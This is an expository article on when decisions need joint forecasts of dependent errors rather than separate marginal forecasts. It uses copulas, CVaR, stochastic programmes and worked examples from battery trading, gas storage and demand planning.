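# Modelling dependence between forecast errors for joint decisions, and when separate forecasts are good enough

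## What a joint forecast adds to separate forecasts

Many decisions depend on several uncertain quantities, such as electricity prices over a day, weekly demand over a month or the returns on a set of assets. A forecaster can predict each quantity separately, or also model how the errors in those predictions move together. Modelling this dependence takes more data and work, and it does not always change the best decision.

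The owner of a grid battery faces such a decision every day. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, study an owner who trades in the German day-ahead auction, which clears at noon for delivery on the following day. Before noon the owner must pick the hours in which to buy power and charge, and the later hours in which to sell it again, without knowing any of the 24 prices. (The market has recently moved to quarter-hours, which makes 96.)

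A *marginal forecast* is a probability distribution for one outcome, such as the price in hour 18, so the owner would need 24 of them. A *joint forecast* is one probability distribution for all 24 prices, including how they vary together. The *forecast error* is the outcome minus its forecast. If the owner expects 100 euros per megawatt-hour in hour 18 and the price is 112, the error is 12. Two errors are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Otherwise they are *dependent*. The simplest measure of dependence is correlation, which is the covariance of the two errors divided by the product of their standard deviations, and lies between −1 and 1. The covariance is the average product of the two errors after subtracting the mean of each.

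The owner earns the difference between the selling price and the buying price, so dependence between their forecast errors matters. If both prices come in 12 euros above forecast, the profit is what the owner expected. If only the buying price does, the owner earns 12 euros less than expected on each megawatt-hour.

### One set of marginals, many joint forecasts

Hirsch and Ziel run a simulation with two hours whose mean prices are 90 and 100 and whose standard deviations are both 20. These figures settle the marginal forecasts completely if the prices are normally distributed, yet they leave the risk of the trade open. For two outcomes with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the sum or difference is

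$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2 \pm 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

with the plus sign for the sum and the minus sign for the difference. With both standard deviations at 20, this gives:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that buying at 90 and selling at 100 loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 37.9 | 12.6 | 21% |
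| −0.8 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 40% |

The expected gain is 10 euros in every row. A battery that loses 5% of the energy on the way in and again on the way out would cut that gain to about 0.3 euros, while the standard deviation at a correlation of 0.8 would barely move, from 12.6 to 12.8. (Anyone who takes the variance formula for the battery from Hirsch and Ziel should use the version with a minus before the correlation term. One line of the paper prints a plus.)

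Positive dependence therefore helps the battery owner and hurts a factory that has to buy power in both hours. Forecasters most often go wrong in the factory's case, because assuming independence makes a total look safer than it is. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Grothe, Kächele and Krüger, 2022) measures this effect on the daily price of a typical German industrial load, a weighted sum of the 24 hourly prices. Over 2016 and 2017, intervals that should have contained 93.33% of the daily prices contained 54.81% when the hours were treated as independent and 93.27% when their dependence was modelled. The marginal forecasts were the same in both cases.

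Better marginals would not have closed that gap. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove that for any continuous marginals, at least two joint distributions have those marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path, such as a five-day loss above some limit. They raise the point because of pretrained forecasting models, neural networks that are trained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further fitting. Two-thirds of the models they surveyed produce only a single value or a parametric distribution for each time step. Chronos produces whole simulated paths. Its successor, Chronos-2, is faster and more accurate but produces quantiles for each step, so a user who needs the dependence has to get it from another source.

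### Sklar's theorem and the copula

Bringing it in from elsewhere is legitimate because one can split any joint distribution into its marginals and a remainder. Abe Sklar proved this in 1959. Let $F(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ be the probability that every outcome stays at or below its own threshold, and let $F_1,\dots,F_n$ be the marginal distribution functions. Then there is a function $C$, the *copula*, such that

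$$F(y_1,\dots,y_n)=C\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_n(y_n)\big).$$

The inputs of $C$ are probabilities between 0 and 1, not prices. If the marginals are continuous, $C$ is unique. The theorem also states the converse, that any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, and forecasters rely on this constantly.

The copula describes how high and low positions in the separate distributions go together, for instance how often the price in hour 18 lands in the top tenth of its own distribution when the price in hour 17 does too. It contains nothing about a price's level, spread or skewness. Covariance depends on both the copula and the separate distributions. In the example above, the covariance at a correlation of 0.8 is 320, and it would be 1,280 if both standard deviations doubled, even though the copula would not change.

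A simple way to compare copulas is to ask how often both prices fall below their medians. Under independence the copula multiplies its inputs, and the answer is 25%. If the prices move in perfect step, it is 50%, and if they move in perfect opposition it is zero. The *Gaussian copula*, the copula of a multivariate normal distribution, covers the ground in between:

$$C(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\Phi_\Sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(u_1),\dots,\Phi^{-1}(u_n)\big),$$

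where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi_\Sigma$ is its multivariate counterpart with correlation matrix $\Sigma$. At a correlation of 0.8, both prices fall below their medians about 40% of the time. The name misleads some people into thinking that the prices themselves must be normal. They need not be: the forecaster can attach this copula to marginals of any shape, and the normal distribution serves only to describe the dependence. For 24 hours the matrix has 276 separate correlations, which the forecaster has to estimate from past errors by methods that a later section describes.

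### Why forecast errors move together

The most obvious cause of dependence between forecast errors is an unexpected event that affects several hours. If the wind drops below its forecast in the afternoon, the prices of several neighbouring hours come in high together. This is hard to avoid because the periods the forecasts cover overlap. The period from noon today to hour 10 tomorrow lies inside the period from noon today to hour 18 tomorrow, so an event in the shared part can affect both errors. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) uses the same reasoning, treating two errors as independent if the periods from forecast date to target date do not overlap, and as typically dependent if they do.

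Ignoring dependence between forecast errors matters more when shocks persist. Suppose that weekly demand follows a random walk, so that each week's shock, with standard deviation $\sigma$, stays in the level permanently. The error one week ahead is the first shock, and the error two weeks ahead is the sum of the first two, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.71. In a four-week total, the first shock counts four times, the second three times, and so on, which gives the total a variance of $(16+9+4+1)\sigma^2=30\sigma^2$. Adding the variances of the four marginal forecasts would give only $10\sigma^2$. For this reason, *Path Forecast Evaluation* (2007) calls for the joint distribution of a forecast path instead of a separate marginal for each horizon.

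Forecast errors can be dependent even when the outcomes are independent. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the calculation of safety stocks when demand is forecasted*, consider a stockholder who needs the variance of demand over the whole delivery time of an order. The usual method multiplies the variance for one period by the number of periods, which is wrong because the forecast errors in those periods are positively correlated. In their simplest case, demand is independent between periods, but the stockholder estimates its mean from past data, so any error in that estimate affects the forecasts for all future periods equally. With ten past observations, the correlation between any two forecast errors is only 1/11, but over a five-period delivery time it raises the variance of the total error from 5.5 to 7.5 times the variance of demand in one period.

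This last case shows that dependence between errors is different from dependence between outcomes. In stock control, *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* makes a related distinction between the variability of demand around its mean and uncertainty, which is the distribution of the forecast errors, and it ties safety stocks to uncertainty. Electricity prices are the opposite case to the stockholder's. Morning and evening prices rise and fall together over the year, in large part because both follow the cost of gas, but the forecaster already knows roughly what gas costs. Suppose that this known component has a standard deviation of 30 across days and that each hour adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. The prices then have a correlation of 0.69, but the errors are uncorrelated. A forecaster who used 0.69 as the correlation between the errors would give the sum of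 the two prices a standard deviation of 36.8, when the correct figure is 28.3.

A joint forecast is therefore built from a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. Using past prices alone will usually overstate the dependence that remains between forecast errors, and a better forecasting model tends to make the overstatement larger.

### From the joint forecast to a decision

An optimiser rarely works with a distribution function in 24 dimensions. Instead, the forecaster draws *scenarios* from it, each a simulated set of values for all outcomes, here a complete day of prices. Grothe and colleagues give a toy example with seven scenarios. The table lists the midnight and 18:00 prices from these scenarios, then pairs the same prices in two other ways.

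| Price at midnight | Price at 18:00, as in the example | Same evening prices, in step | Same evening prices, in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 36.5 | 26.7 | 74.2 |
| 16.1 | 26.7 | 36.5 | 64.4 |
| 23.6 | 64.4 | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| 30.3 | 57.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 37.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 43.9 |
| 44.5 | 43.9 | 64.4 | 36.5 |
| 54.5 | 50.5 | 74.2 | 26.7 |
| **Average gain from buying at midnight and selling at 18:00** | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
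| **Average of the two worst gains** | −2.3 | 19.8 | −17.9 |

All three evening columns hold the same numbers, so their marginals are identical, and the copula is only the order of the numbers. The forecaster gets *independent scenarios* by drawing each hour from its marginal forecast without regard to the others, which amounts to shuffling each column at random.

A *risk-neutral* owner, who cares only about expected profit, values this trade at 20.2 whichever column is right. A *risk-averse* owner also cares about the spread of the profit or about its bad tail, and for that owner the columns describe very different trades. The bottom row is a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over the worst share of cases, here two cases out of seven. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it for losses: the value at risk at level $\beta$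 is the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability $\beta$, and the CVaR is the expected loss beyond that amount. A CVaR at level 95% is thus the average over the worst 5%, though some authors and programs label the same quantity by the 5%. With $q$ equally likely scenarios and losses $L_1,\dots,L_q$, it comes to

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_{a}\Big\{a+\frac{1}{q(1-\beta)}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\max(L_k-a,\,0)\Big\}.$$

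With the formula, there is no need to find the worst cases first, and when the losses are linear in the decision, the whole problem becomes a linear programme. If profits are normally distributed, scenarios are unnecessary, because the average over the worst 5% is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. For the trade between the hours at 90 and 100, that average is −48 euros at a correlation of zero, −16 at 0.8 and −68 at −0.8.

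Risk aversion can change a decision even when only one quantity is uncertain. In *Two-stage stochastic programs*, a tutorial for the optimisation software JuMP, a baker must make pies in the morning before knowing the day's demand. The baker makes 206 pies to maximise expected profit, but 188 to maximise the average profit over the worst 40% of days.

The baker's problem is a small *two-stage stochastic programme*, an optimisation in which the decision-maker makes some choices before the outcome is known and others, called *recourse*, afterwards. *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets* (Beykirch, Janke and Steinke, 2022) uses this form for market bids. The operator of a local power system first submits the bid, and later decides how to run the plant and storage and pays for any imbalance. The battery owner in the simplest version of the problem has no recourse, because the bids fix both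 trades and only the prices are still unknown.

The online NEOS Guide to optimisation works through an example with recourse and two uncertain quantities. A gas company buys gas at 5 dollars a unit this year, can store some of it for 1 dollar a unit, and faces three equally likely winters next year:

| Winter | Gas price next year | Demand next year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0 | 100 |
| Cold | 6.0 | 150 |
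| Very cold | 7.5 | 180 |

If the company plans for the average price and average demand, it stores 143 units, at an expected total cost of 1,479 dollars. With the stochastic programme, it stores 100 units and buys the rest next year if the winter turns out cold, at an expected total cost of 1,400 dollars.

Price and demand are strongly dependent in these scenarios because cold weather raises both. If the company treated them as independent, it would pair every price with every demand, giving nine equally likely scenarios with the same marginals. The expected cost of storing 100 units would then fall to 1,367 dollars. This would be an underestimate of 33 dollars, because the company would ignore that it has to buy extra gas when gas is expensive. The error would not change the decision in this example, since storing 100 units would still be the best plan.

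## Which decisions need a joint forecast

The gas company in the NEOS Guide example could treat price and demand as independent and still store the right amount. Part of the reason lies in the form of its cost function, and the company could have checked that before modelling any dependence. The check works for any risk-neutral decision-maker who can write down the objective and the constraints. (Risk aversion changes the answer, because it passes the total profit through a curve and so brings all the outcomes together.)

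### A test on the cost function

Let $x$ stand for the choices the decision-maker makes now, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the uncertain outcomes, and $g(x,y)$ for the resulting cost. If the decision-maker can still react later, $g$ includes the cheapest reaction to each $y$. A constraint that contains an uncertain quantity then appears in $g$ as an extra cost or a kink. There are three ways in which the outcomes can enter:

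1. If every outcome enters linearly, so that $g=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i+b(x)$, expected values are enough, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.
2. If each outcome enters through a curve of its own, so that $g=\sum_i g_i(x,y_i)$, the marginal forecasts are enough, for the same reason.
3. If some term contains several outcomes together and also depends on $x$, the decision-maker needs the joint distribution of those outcomes, or at least a part of it such as their covariance.

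When the algebra is messy, a swap does the same job. Take a high and a low value for two of the outcomes, hold the others fixed, and compare

$$g(x;\text{high},\text{high})+g(x;\text{low},\text{low})\quad\text{with}\quad g(x;\text{high},\text{low})+g(x;\text{low},\text{high}).$$

Both sides use the same four values and differ only in how they pair them. If the two sides are equal for all values, dependence between these outcomes cannot affect the expected cost. If their difference is the same for every $x$, dependence changes the expected cost but not the best decision.

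The gas company example shows both effects. If the company stores $s$ units, up to 100, its bill next year is $p(d-s)=pd-ps$, where $p$ is next year's price and $d$ is demand. The term $pd$ depends on price and demand but not on $s$. Its expected value is the average price times the average demand, plus the covariance of price and demand, which is 32.8. Independent scenarios omit this covariance, which accounts for the whole 33 dollars by which they understated the cost.

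Beyond 100 units, the company may store more than it needs, and the bill becomes $p\max(d-s,0)$. Dependence can then affect the choice. A further stored unit saves an average of 4.50 dollars in the three actual winters, but only 4.11 dollars in the independent scenarios. Since a stored unit costs 6 dollars, the company stops at 100 in both cases. If it cost 4.30 dollars, the company would store 150 units using the actual winters and 100 using the independent scenarios.

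### When expected values or marginals are enough

Liu (2026) states the general linear case in *Decision-Focused Learning*. If the constraints are known and the uncertain coefficients $c$ multiply the decision $w$, then $\mathbb{E}[c^\top w]=\mathbb{E}[c]^\top w$, so only the mean of $c$ affects the expected objective. An example is finding the cheapest route through a network with uncertain travel costs.

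Separate price forecasts are also enough for the battery on a fixed schedule, because its owner chooses the volumes a day ahead and each price multiplies a volume that is already fixed. The charge limits link the owner's decisions across hours, but they don't link the prices. Beykirch and colleagues show that the same holds for a power plant with start-up costs, as long as prices are the only uncertainty and the operator's own trades don't move them. Once the operator has sold a volume at whatever price the market sets, the cheapest way of producing it no longer depends on that price. More complicated operating constraints would not change this.

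Hirsch and Ziel show that most of the expected prices are unimportant for a battery that can fill or empty in one hour. The owner buys in the hour with the lowest expected price and sells in the hour with the highest, provided the purchase comes first and the price gap covers the energy losses. A forecast that gets those two hours right leads to the same bids even if it is badly wrong about the rest. It can still do poorly for a four-hour battery, which trades in more hours.

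Demand is different, because being short usually costs more than having too much. Suppose an operator buys electricity for each hour a day ahead and, net of the purchase price, loses $b$ on each unit short and $o$ on each unit left over. The cost for the day is

$$\sum_t \Big(b\,\max(\delta_t-V_t,0)+o\,\max(V_t-\delta_t,0)\Big),$$

where $V_t$ is the purchase and $\delta_t$ the *residual demand*, which is demand minus the operator's own renewable generation. Each hour has a kinked curve of its own. The best purchase is the level that demand stays below with probability $b/(b+o)$, so with a loss of 90 euros on a missing unit and 10 on a spare one, the operator buys the 90% quantile. The expected demand would be too little, but 24 marginal forecasts are enough. Errors that move together make the day's bill less predictable without changing its expected value. A plant that can start for free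 doesn't change this either, since the operator can decide its output hour by hour.

In one special case demand drops out of the decision altogether. If the operator settles shortages and surpluses at a single imbalance price $\beta_t$, the cost in each hour is

$$\pi_tV_t+\beta_t(\delta_t-V_t)=(\pi_t-\beta_t)V_t+\beta_t\delta_t,$$

with $\pi_t$ the day-ahead price. Demand and the imbalance price may well rise together, but the term that contains both does not contain $V_t$. The operator needs only the two expected prices.

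### Links between periods

Estimating start-up costs when demand is uncertain requires a joint forecast of neighbouring hours, because a start happens when the plant is off in one hour and on in the next. Suppose a plant runs whenever residual demand is above its median. If the hours are independent, the chance of a start in any given hour is 25%, or six expected starts a day. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring hours, the chance is 10%, or about two and a half expected starts a day.

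Beykirch and colleagues conclude that the operator needs the joint distribution of demand for each pair of neighbouring hours. Strictly, these pairs are enough only if the plant's state in each hour depends on that hour's demand alone. Suppose running the plant saves 20 euros in an hour of high demand and loses 4 in an hour of low demand, while a start costs 10. If demand is high, then low, then high again, an operator who knows this in advance will keep the plant running through the middle hour, so the choice depends on demand in all three hours. Pairs would still be enough if each hour's demand depended on earlier demand only through the previous hour's demand, because they would then determine the whole joint distribution.

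Storage links all the hours of the day. Energy that the operator takes from a battery in hour 3 is unavailable in hour 17, so the cost of a shortage depends on all the earlier errors. Suppose a battery holds 3 megawatt-hours in reserve and the demand errors in four hours each have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt-hour. The chance that their total exceeds the reserve is 7% if the errors are independent and 21% if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. An operator choosing how much to buy in advance therefore needs the joint distribution of demand over all hours.

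### Bids that depend on the price

Many traders submit a *bidding curve*, which states how much they will trade at each possible price. This can make the problem easier. For example, a plant with fuel cost $c$ per unit and no start-up cost earns $\pi-c$ on each unit it sells at price $\pi$, so its owner offers full output above $c$ and nothing below it. Because this is the best response to every price, the owner needs no forecast.

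For a battery, the problem is much harder when the owner submits a bidding curve instead of a fixed schedule. The price then determines how many units the owner trades as well as what each unit costs or earns, and the owner can sell in the evening only what an earlier bid has bought.

Hirsch and Ziel analyse a simple version in which the owner places a buy order and a sell order that execute together or not at all. The buy order has a limit at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of its price, and the sell order has a limit at the $\alpha$ quantile of its own. The probability that both execute is

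$$(1-\alpha)-C(1-\alpha,\alpha),$$

where $C$ is the copula of the two prices. In their simulation of the two hours with mean prices of 90 and 100, more correlation means fewer trades and lower profits. If the owner sets both limits at the medians and the battery loses no energy, the normal distribution gives these values:

| Correlation | Chance that both orders execute | Expected gain with limits | Expected gain on a fixed schedule |
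|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 2.6 | 10 |

An owner who assumed independence would choose the limits, expecting to do slightly better with them. At a correlation of 0.8, they would cost that owner about three-quarters of the gain. Positive dependence makes the fixed trade safer, but it also makes a cheap purchase less likely to coincide with an expensive sale. An owner who bids in all 24 hours without linking the orders needs the full joint distribution of prices, because the stored charge in any hour depends on every bid accepted so far.

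When volume is uncertain, the dependence between price and demand within the same hour also matters. A buyer with a bidding curve can choose a different purchase at each price, and the best purchase depends on the likely demand at that price. Suppose missing electricity costs 200 euros per unit and surplus electricity is worthless. At a price of 100 euros, the buyer should then purchase the median demand given that price. Suppose also that price and demand are jointly normal, with a mean demand of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and a mean price of 50 euros and a standard deviation of 25. A buyer who assumes independence purchases 100 units, but with a correlation of only 0.2, the median demand at that price is 108 units.

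### The requirements for an energy system

Beykirch and colleagues derive these cases from one two-stage programme with a power plant, a storage unit, uncertain prices and uncertain residual demand. Their results are as follows:

| System | Known residual demand, fixed schedule | Known residual demand, bidding curve | Uncertain residual demand, fixed schedule | Uncertain residual demand, bidding curve |
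|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases only, or a plant without start-up costs | Expected price | No forecast | Expected price; marginal distributions of demand | Joint distribution of price and demand in each hour |
| Plant with start-up costs | Expected price | Joint distribution of prices in neighbouring hours | Expected price; joint distribution of demand in neighbouring hours | Joint distribution of prices and demand in neighbouring hours |
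| Storage | Expected price | Joint distribution of all prices | Expected price; joint distribution of demand in all hours | Joint distribution of all prices and demand in all hours |

Seven of the twelve cells need a joint forecast, but only the three storage cells outside the first column need one that covers the whole day. For prices, a fixed schedule never needs more than the expected price. The table assumes a risk-neutral operator in a liquid market and leaves out grid fees and block bids, which are offers for several hours at once. Subject to the qualification about start-up costs, it shows which simpler forecasts can match the best possible result. In practice, these simpler forecasts may even do better than more complex ones, because a distribution in many dimensions takes more scenarios to represent.

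### A simulation with start-up costs

A decision may depend only slightly on the joint distribution. Beykirch and colleagues test how much it matters for a plant with start-up costs that submits bidding curves for two periods. The plant is initially off. They hold constant the total possible cost, which is one start plus fuel for both periods, and vary both the start-up cost's share of that total and the correlation between the two periods' prices. Prices are normally distributed, with a mean of 45% of the total in each period and a standard deviation of 10%.

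The optimiser receives 300 scenarios from one of three forecasts: the correct joint distribution, the correct marginals with independence between them, or the expected prices alone. It also receives 30 extra scenarios with 1% of the total weight, so that it can choose bid prices outside the sampled scenarios. The researchers evaluate each set of bids on 10,000 draws from the true distribution and average the results over ten runs.

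Without start-up costs, the probabilistic forecasts are no better than expected prices. Their advantage grows with the share of the start-up cost and shrinks as the correlation rises. The joint forecast is clearly better than the marginal forecasts only when the correlation is very strong.

The cost function helps to explain this. If the plant sells one unit in period $t$ whenever the price reaches the bid $b_t$, the expected start-up cost is

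$$c^{ST}\big[P(\pi_1\ge b_1)+P(\pi_2\ge b_2)-P(\pi_1\ge b_1,\ \pi_2\ge b_2)\big],$$

because running in both periods takes only one start. Everything else in the expected profit depends on one price at a time. Dependence therefore works only through the chance that the market accepts both bids, and the start-up cost limits what that chance is worth.

The simulation favours the joint forecast by supplying the true correlation, which a forecaster would have to estimate. But it tests the effect of dependence only mildly, because dependence has much less room to build up over two periods than over 24. The simulation supports using marginals for a flexible plant with moderate correlation, but not for a battery with price-dependent bids, where periods are linked across the whole day.

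In the talk *Evaluation of Electricity Price Forecasts with Multi-Stage Stochastic Programs*, Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2019) used real data to simulate bids for the first half of 2019 by a 200-megawatt gas plant with start-up costs. Day-ahead revenue was 704,718 euros with scenarios from a Gaussian copula and 624,890 euros with independent scenarios. The marginal forecasts also differed, so the 13% gain does not measure the value of modelling dependence.

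Beykirch (2025) found in *On the Value of Probabilistic Forecasts for the Stochastic Optimization* that probabilistic demand forecasts significantly improved schedules for a university campus, while expected values were sufficient for prices. Joint demand forecasts across two or more hours did no better than separate probabilistic forecasts for each hour.

### The argument that joint forecasts are essential

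Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *From Predictions to Decisions*: a broad class of decisions requires accurate joint forecasts, not just accurate marginals. They begin with two forecasters of a coin that may be biased. One believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give each toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first gives five tails in a row a 0.4% chance and the second gives it a 33% chance.

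Their first decision problem is to recommend two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. The goal is to maximise the chance that the user enjoys at least one.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a type 1 user enjoys it | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Chance that a type 2 user enjoys it | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Marginal forecast | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

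Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal forecasts, but either type of user has a 13% chance of disliking both. The user is almost certain to enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2. The outcomes are independent once the user's type is known, so all the dependence comes from uncertainty about the type, much as uncertainty about mean demand links a stockholder's forecast errors.

The structural test leads to the same conclusion. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the user enjoys film $i$ and 0 otherwise, the payoff from films $i$ and $j$ is $Y_i+Y_j-Y_iY_j$, and the product term depends on which films the system recommends. If the goal were to maximise the expected number of films the user enjoys, the payoff would have no product term, and films 3 and 4 would be the right choice, with an expected number of 1.23 against 1.

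Their other examples concern decisions in sequence. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the decision-maker repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees its reward. Suppose that all but one of the options give 1 or 0 with equal probability each time. The last option always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The marginal forecasts are all 50%, so they give no reason to try the last option first. But a single try reveals all its future rewards. Someone who tries it first, then keeps it if it gives 1 and switches if it gives 0, averages about 0.75 a round in the long run, compared with 0.5 for someone who stays with the other options.

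Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint forecasts are sufficient in such problems. *Regret* is the expected reward that the decision-maker loses by not knowing the best option from the start. Suppose the forecasts of the next $\tau$ rewards from every option are within $\epsilon$ of the correct joint distribution. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A decision-maker who chooses by sampling from these forecasts then has a regret over $T$ rounds of at most

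$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K}+\Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)T.$$

The square root in front is the usual loss from learning, which becomes negligible per round as $T$ grows. The terms in brackets are the loss per round from looking only $\tau$ steps ahead and from errors in the forecast. The bound is loose. With ten options, the term in $\tau$ falls to 0.1 per round only when the forecasts cover 5,000 steps.

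A simpler bound applies to single decisions. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, acting on a joint forecast at distance $d$ from the correct one loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. For two normally distributed errors with correct marginals, wrongly assuming independence gives $d=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. The loss is therefore at most 0.20 at a correlation of 0.2. At a correlation of 0.8 the bound is 1.01, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway.

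Dependence can matter even when a forecaster is scored only on marginal forecasts. Wen and colleagues consider a forecaster who updates a model after each observation without going back to the old data. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible total score, the model must retain all but $\epsilon$ of the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. For example, a forecaster who believes the coin always lands heads or always lands tails should predict heads with certainty after one head, but the marginal forecast of 2/3 doesn't contain the information needed to make that update.

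These results are consistent with the energy table because the decisions are different. Wen and colleagues study payoffs that combine several outcomes, and choices made after seeing earlier outcomes. The battery owner on a fixed schedule faces neither. If the same owner could revise the evening trades after seeing the morning prices, the correlation between the forecast errors would be useful. With normal errors, equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, a morning price 20 euros above its forecast raises the expected evening price by 16 euros. To value that flexibility today, the owner needs the joint distribution. The test therefore has to account for who observes what, when they observe it, and which choices are still open at that point.

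### Questions about a whole path

Perez-Diaz and colleagues start from the questions that users put to a forecast. They distinguish six tasks and work out which form of forecast each one requires:

| Task | Example | Simplest sufficient forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An interval for each step | Alarm limits for a furnace temperature | Marginal |
| A band that holds over the whole path | Computer load during 24 hours of maintenance | Joint |
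| The probability of an event over the horizon | A five-day loss above some limit | Joint |
| The time until a threshold is crossed, or the time spent beyond it | Machine vibration reaching a safety limit | Joint |
| A total over a window | Demand in a holiday week | Expected values for the mean, joint for the distribution |
| Scenarios for planning | Passenger loads on a metro | Joint |

Their advice on evaluation lists totals among the tasks that need only marginal distributions, which is correct for the expected total but not for the distribution of the total.

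Marginals alone cannot settle such questions, and the proof uses the two extreme copulas for a pair of outcomes. If the outcomes move perfectly together, the copula is $\min(u_1,u_2)$, and if they move in perfectly opposite directions, it is $\max(u_1+u_2-1,0)$. Both are compatible with any continuous marginals. The chance that both outcomes fall in their own lowest 5% is 5% under the first copula and zero under the second, so no calculation from the marginals alone could be right for both. The proof extends to longer paths by building the joint distribution from pairs.

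A user can sometimes avoid modelling dependence by accepting wider intervals. If each hourly interval has 99.8% coverage, the band covers all 24 hours with at least 95% probability, however the errors depend on each other. With normal errors, each interval is then 57% wider than an ordinary 95% interval, and this extra width would be unnecessary if the errors were perfectly correlated.

Such caution is harder to apply when a decision depends on the probability of exceeding a limit. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of exceeding its vibration limit in each of the next 24 hours. The chance of at least one exceedance is 71% if the hours are independent, and 5% if the machine exceeds the limit either in every hour or in none. An engineer who services the machine whenever that chance is above 20% would stop it in the first case but not in the second.

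## How risk aversion and the number of linked outcomes change the stakes

A battery owner on a fixed schedule who cares only about expected profit needs only expected prices. If the same owner also wants to avoid bad days, the dependence between prices matters too.

### Curvature in costs and in attitudes to risk

Suppose that the result of a decision depends on a weighted total of two outcomes, $a_1y_1+a_2y_2$, through some function $h$. Whether dependence affects the expected result turns on the cross-derivative

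$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y_1\,\partial y_2}=a_1a_2\,h''(a_1y_1+a_2y_2).$$

This is zero when $h$ is a straight line, so dependence matters only when $h$ is curved. The curvature can come from two sources.

It may lie in the costs themselves, in which case it matters even to a risk-neutral decision-maker. For example, the earlier battery has 3 megawatt-hours in reserve for four hours of demand errors. If missing energy is expensive and spare energy is worthless, the cost has a kink where the reserve runs out. The expected shortage is 0.06 megawatt-hours if the errors are independent and 0.43 if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

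The curvature may also come from the owner's attitude to risk. A risk-averse owner judges total profit by a concave function $u$, under which losing 100 euros hurts more than gaining 100 euros helps. Even if profit is linear in the prices, $u$ is not linear, so the cross-derivative is $a_1a_2u''$, which is no longer zero.

The sign of the cross-derivative shows whether stronger positive dependence raises or lowers the expected value. A function is *supermodular* if pairing high with high and low with low always gives at least as large a sum as the mixed pairs in the swap test. *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (Yin, 2019) shows that, for two joint distributions from the same elliptical family, such as two multivariate normals, the second gives every supermodular function at least as high an expected value exactly when the marginals are the same and none of the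 second's covariances is lower. These conditions remain sufficient for a Gaussian copula with marginals of any shape, because an increasing transformation of each outcome keeps high values high and low values low.

Positive dependence therefore raises the expected cost when the cost is a convex function of a sum. For a risk-averse trader, $u''$ is negative, so positive dependence lowers expected utility when $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same sign (selling in both hours) and raises it when they have opposite signs (buying in one hour and selling in the other).

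### A trade between two hours

Suppose a trader with a battery that loses no energy can buy one megawatt-hour at an expected price of 50 euros and sell it later at an expected 80. Both price forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 euros, and their true correlation is 0.8. The table compares this trade with selling one megawatt-hour in each of the two hours.

| | Expected result | Standard deviation if independent | True standard deviation | Worst-5% average if independent | True worst-5% average |
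|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 50, sell at 80 | 30 | 28.3 | 12.6 | −28 | 4 |
| Sell at 50 and at 80 | 130 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 72 | 52 |

A risk-neutral trader makes the first trade whatever the correlation. A trader who requires a positive CVaR rejects it when assuming independence but accepts it when using the true correlation. Trading a smaller volume would not change the rejection, because the CVaR shrinks in proportion and stays negative. Wrongly assuming independence therefore costs this trader 30 euros of expected profit per megawatt-hour.

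The CVaR turns positive at a correlation of 0.74, so an estimate of 0.7 would also lead the trader to decline. With a month of past errors, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.07, as large as the gap between 0.74 and the true correlation. With a year of errors, it would be about 0.02.

The second row shows the opposite mistake. Suppose a producer has fixed costs of 60 euros and wants its average revenue over the worst 5% of days to cover them. If it assumed independence, it would go ahead, expecting 12 euros to spare, but its average revenue on those days would actually fall 8 euros short.

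Dependence can change which decision is cautious. Shen and Ilic (2023), in *A Mixed Integer Quadratic Program*, study a wind farm that sells power a day ahead and must buy back any shortfall at the real-time price. They simulate two cases that differ only in the correlation between wind and the real-time price, −0.8 or 0.8. When the correlation is negative, a shortfall tends to be expensive, and a more risk-averse farm offers less power. When it is positive, low wind tends to come with cheap replacement power, so the worst outcomes are mostly days on which the farm sold too little in advance. A more risk-averse farm then asks a lower price for its last and least certain block of power, so that the block sells more often.

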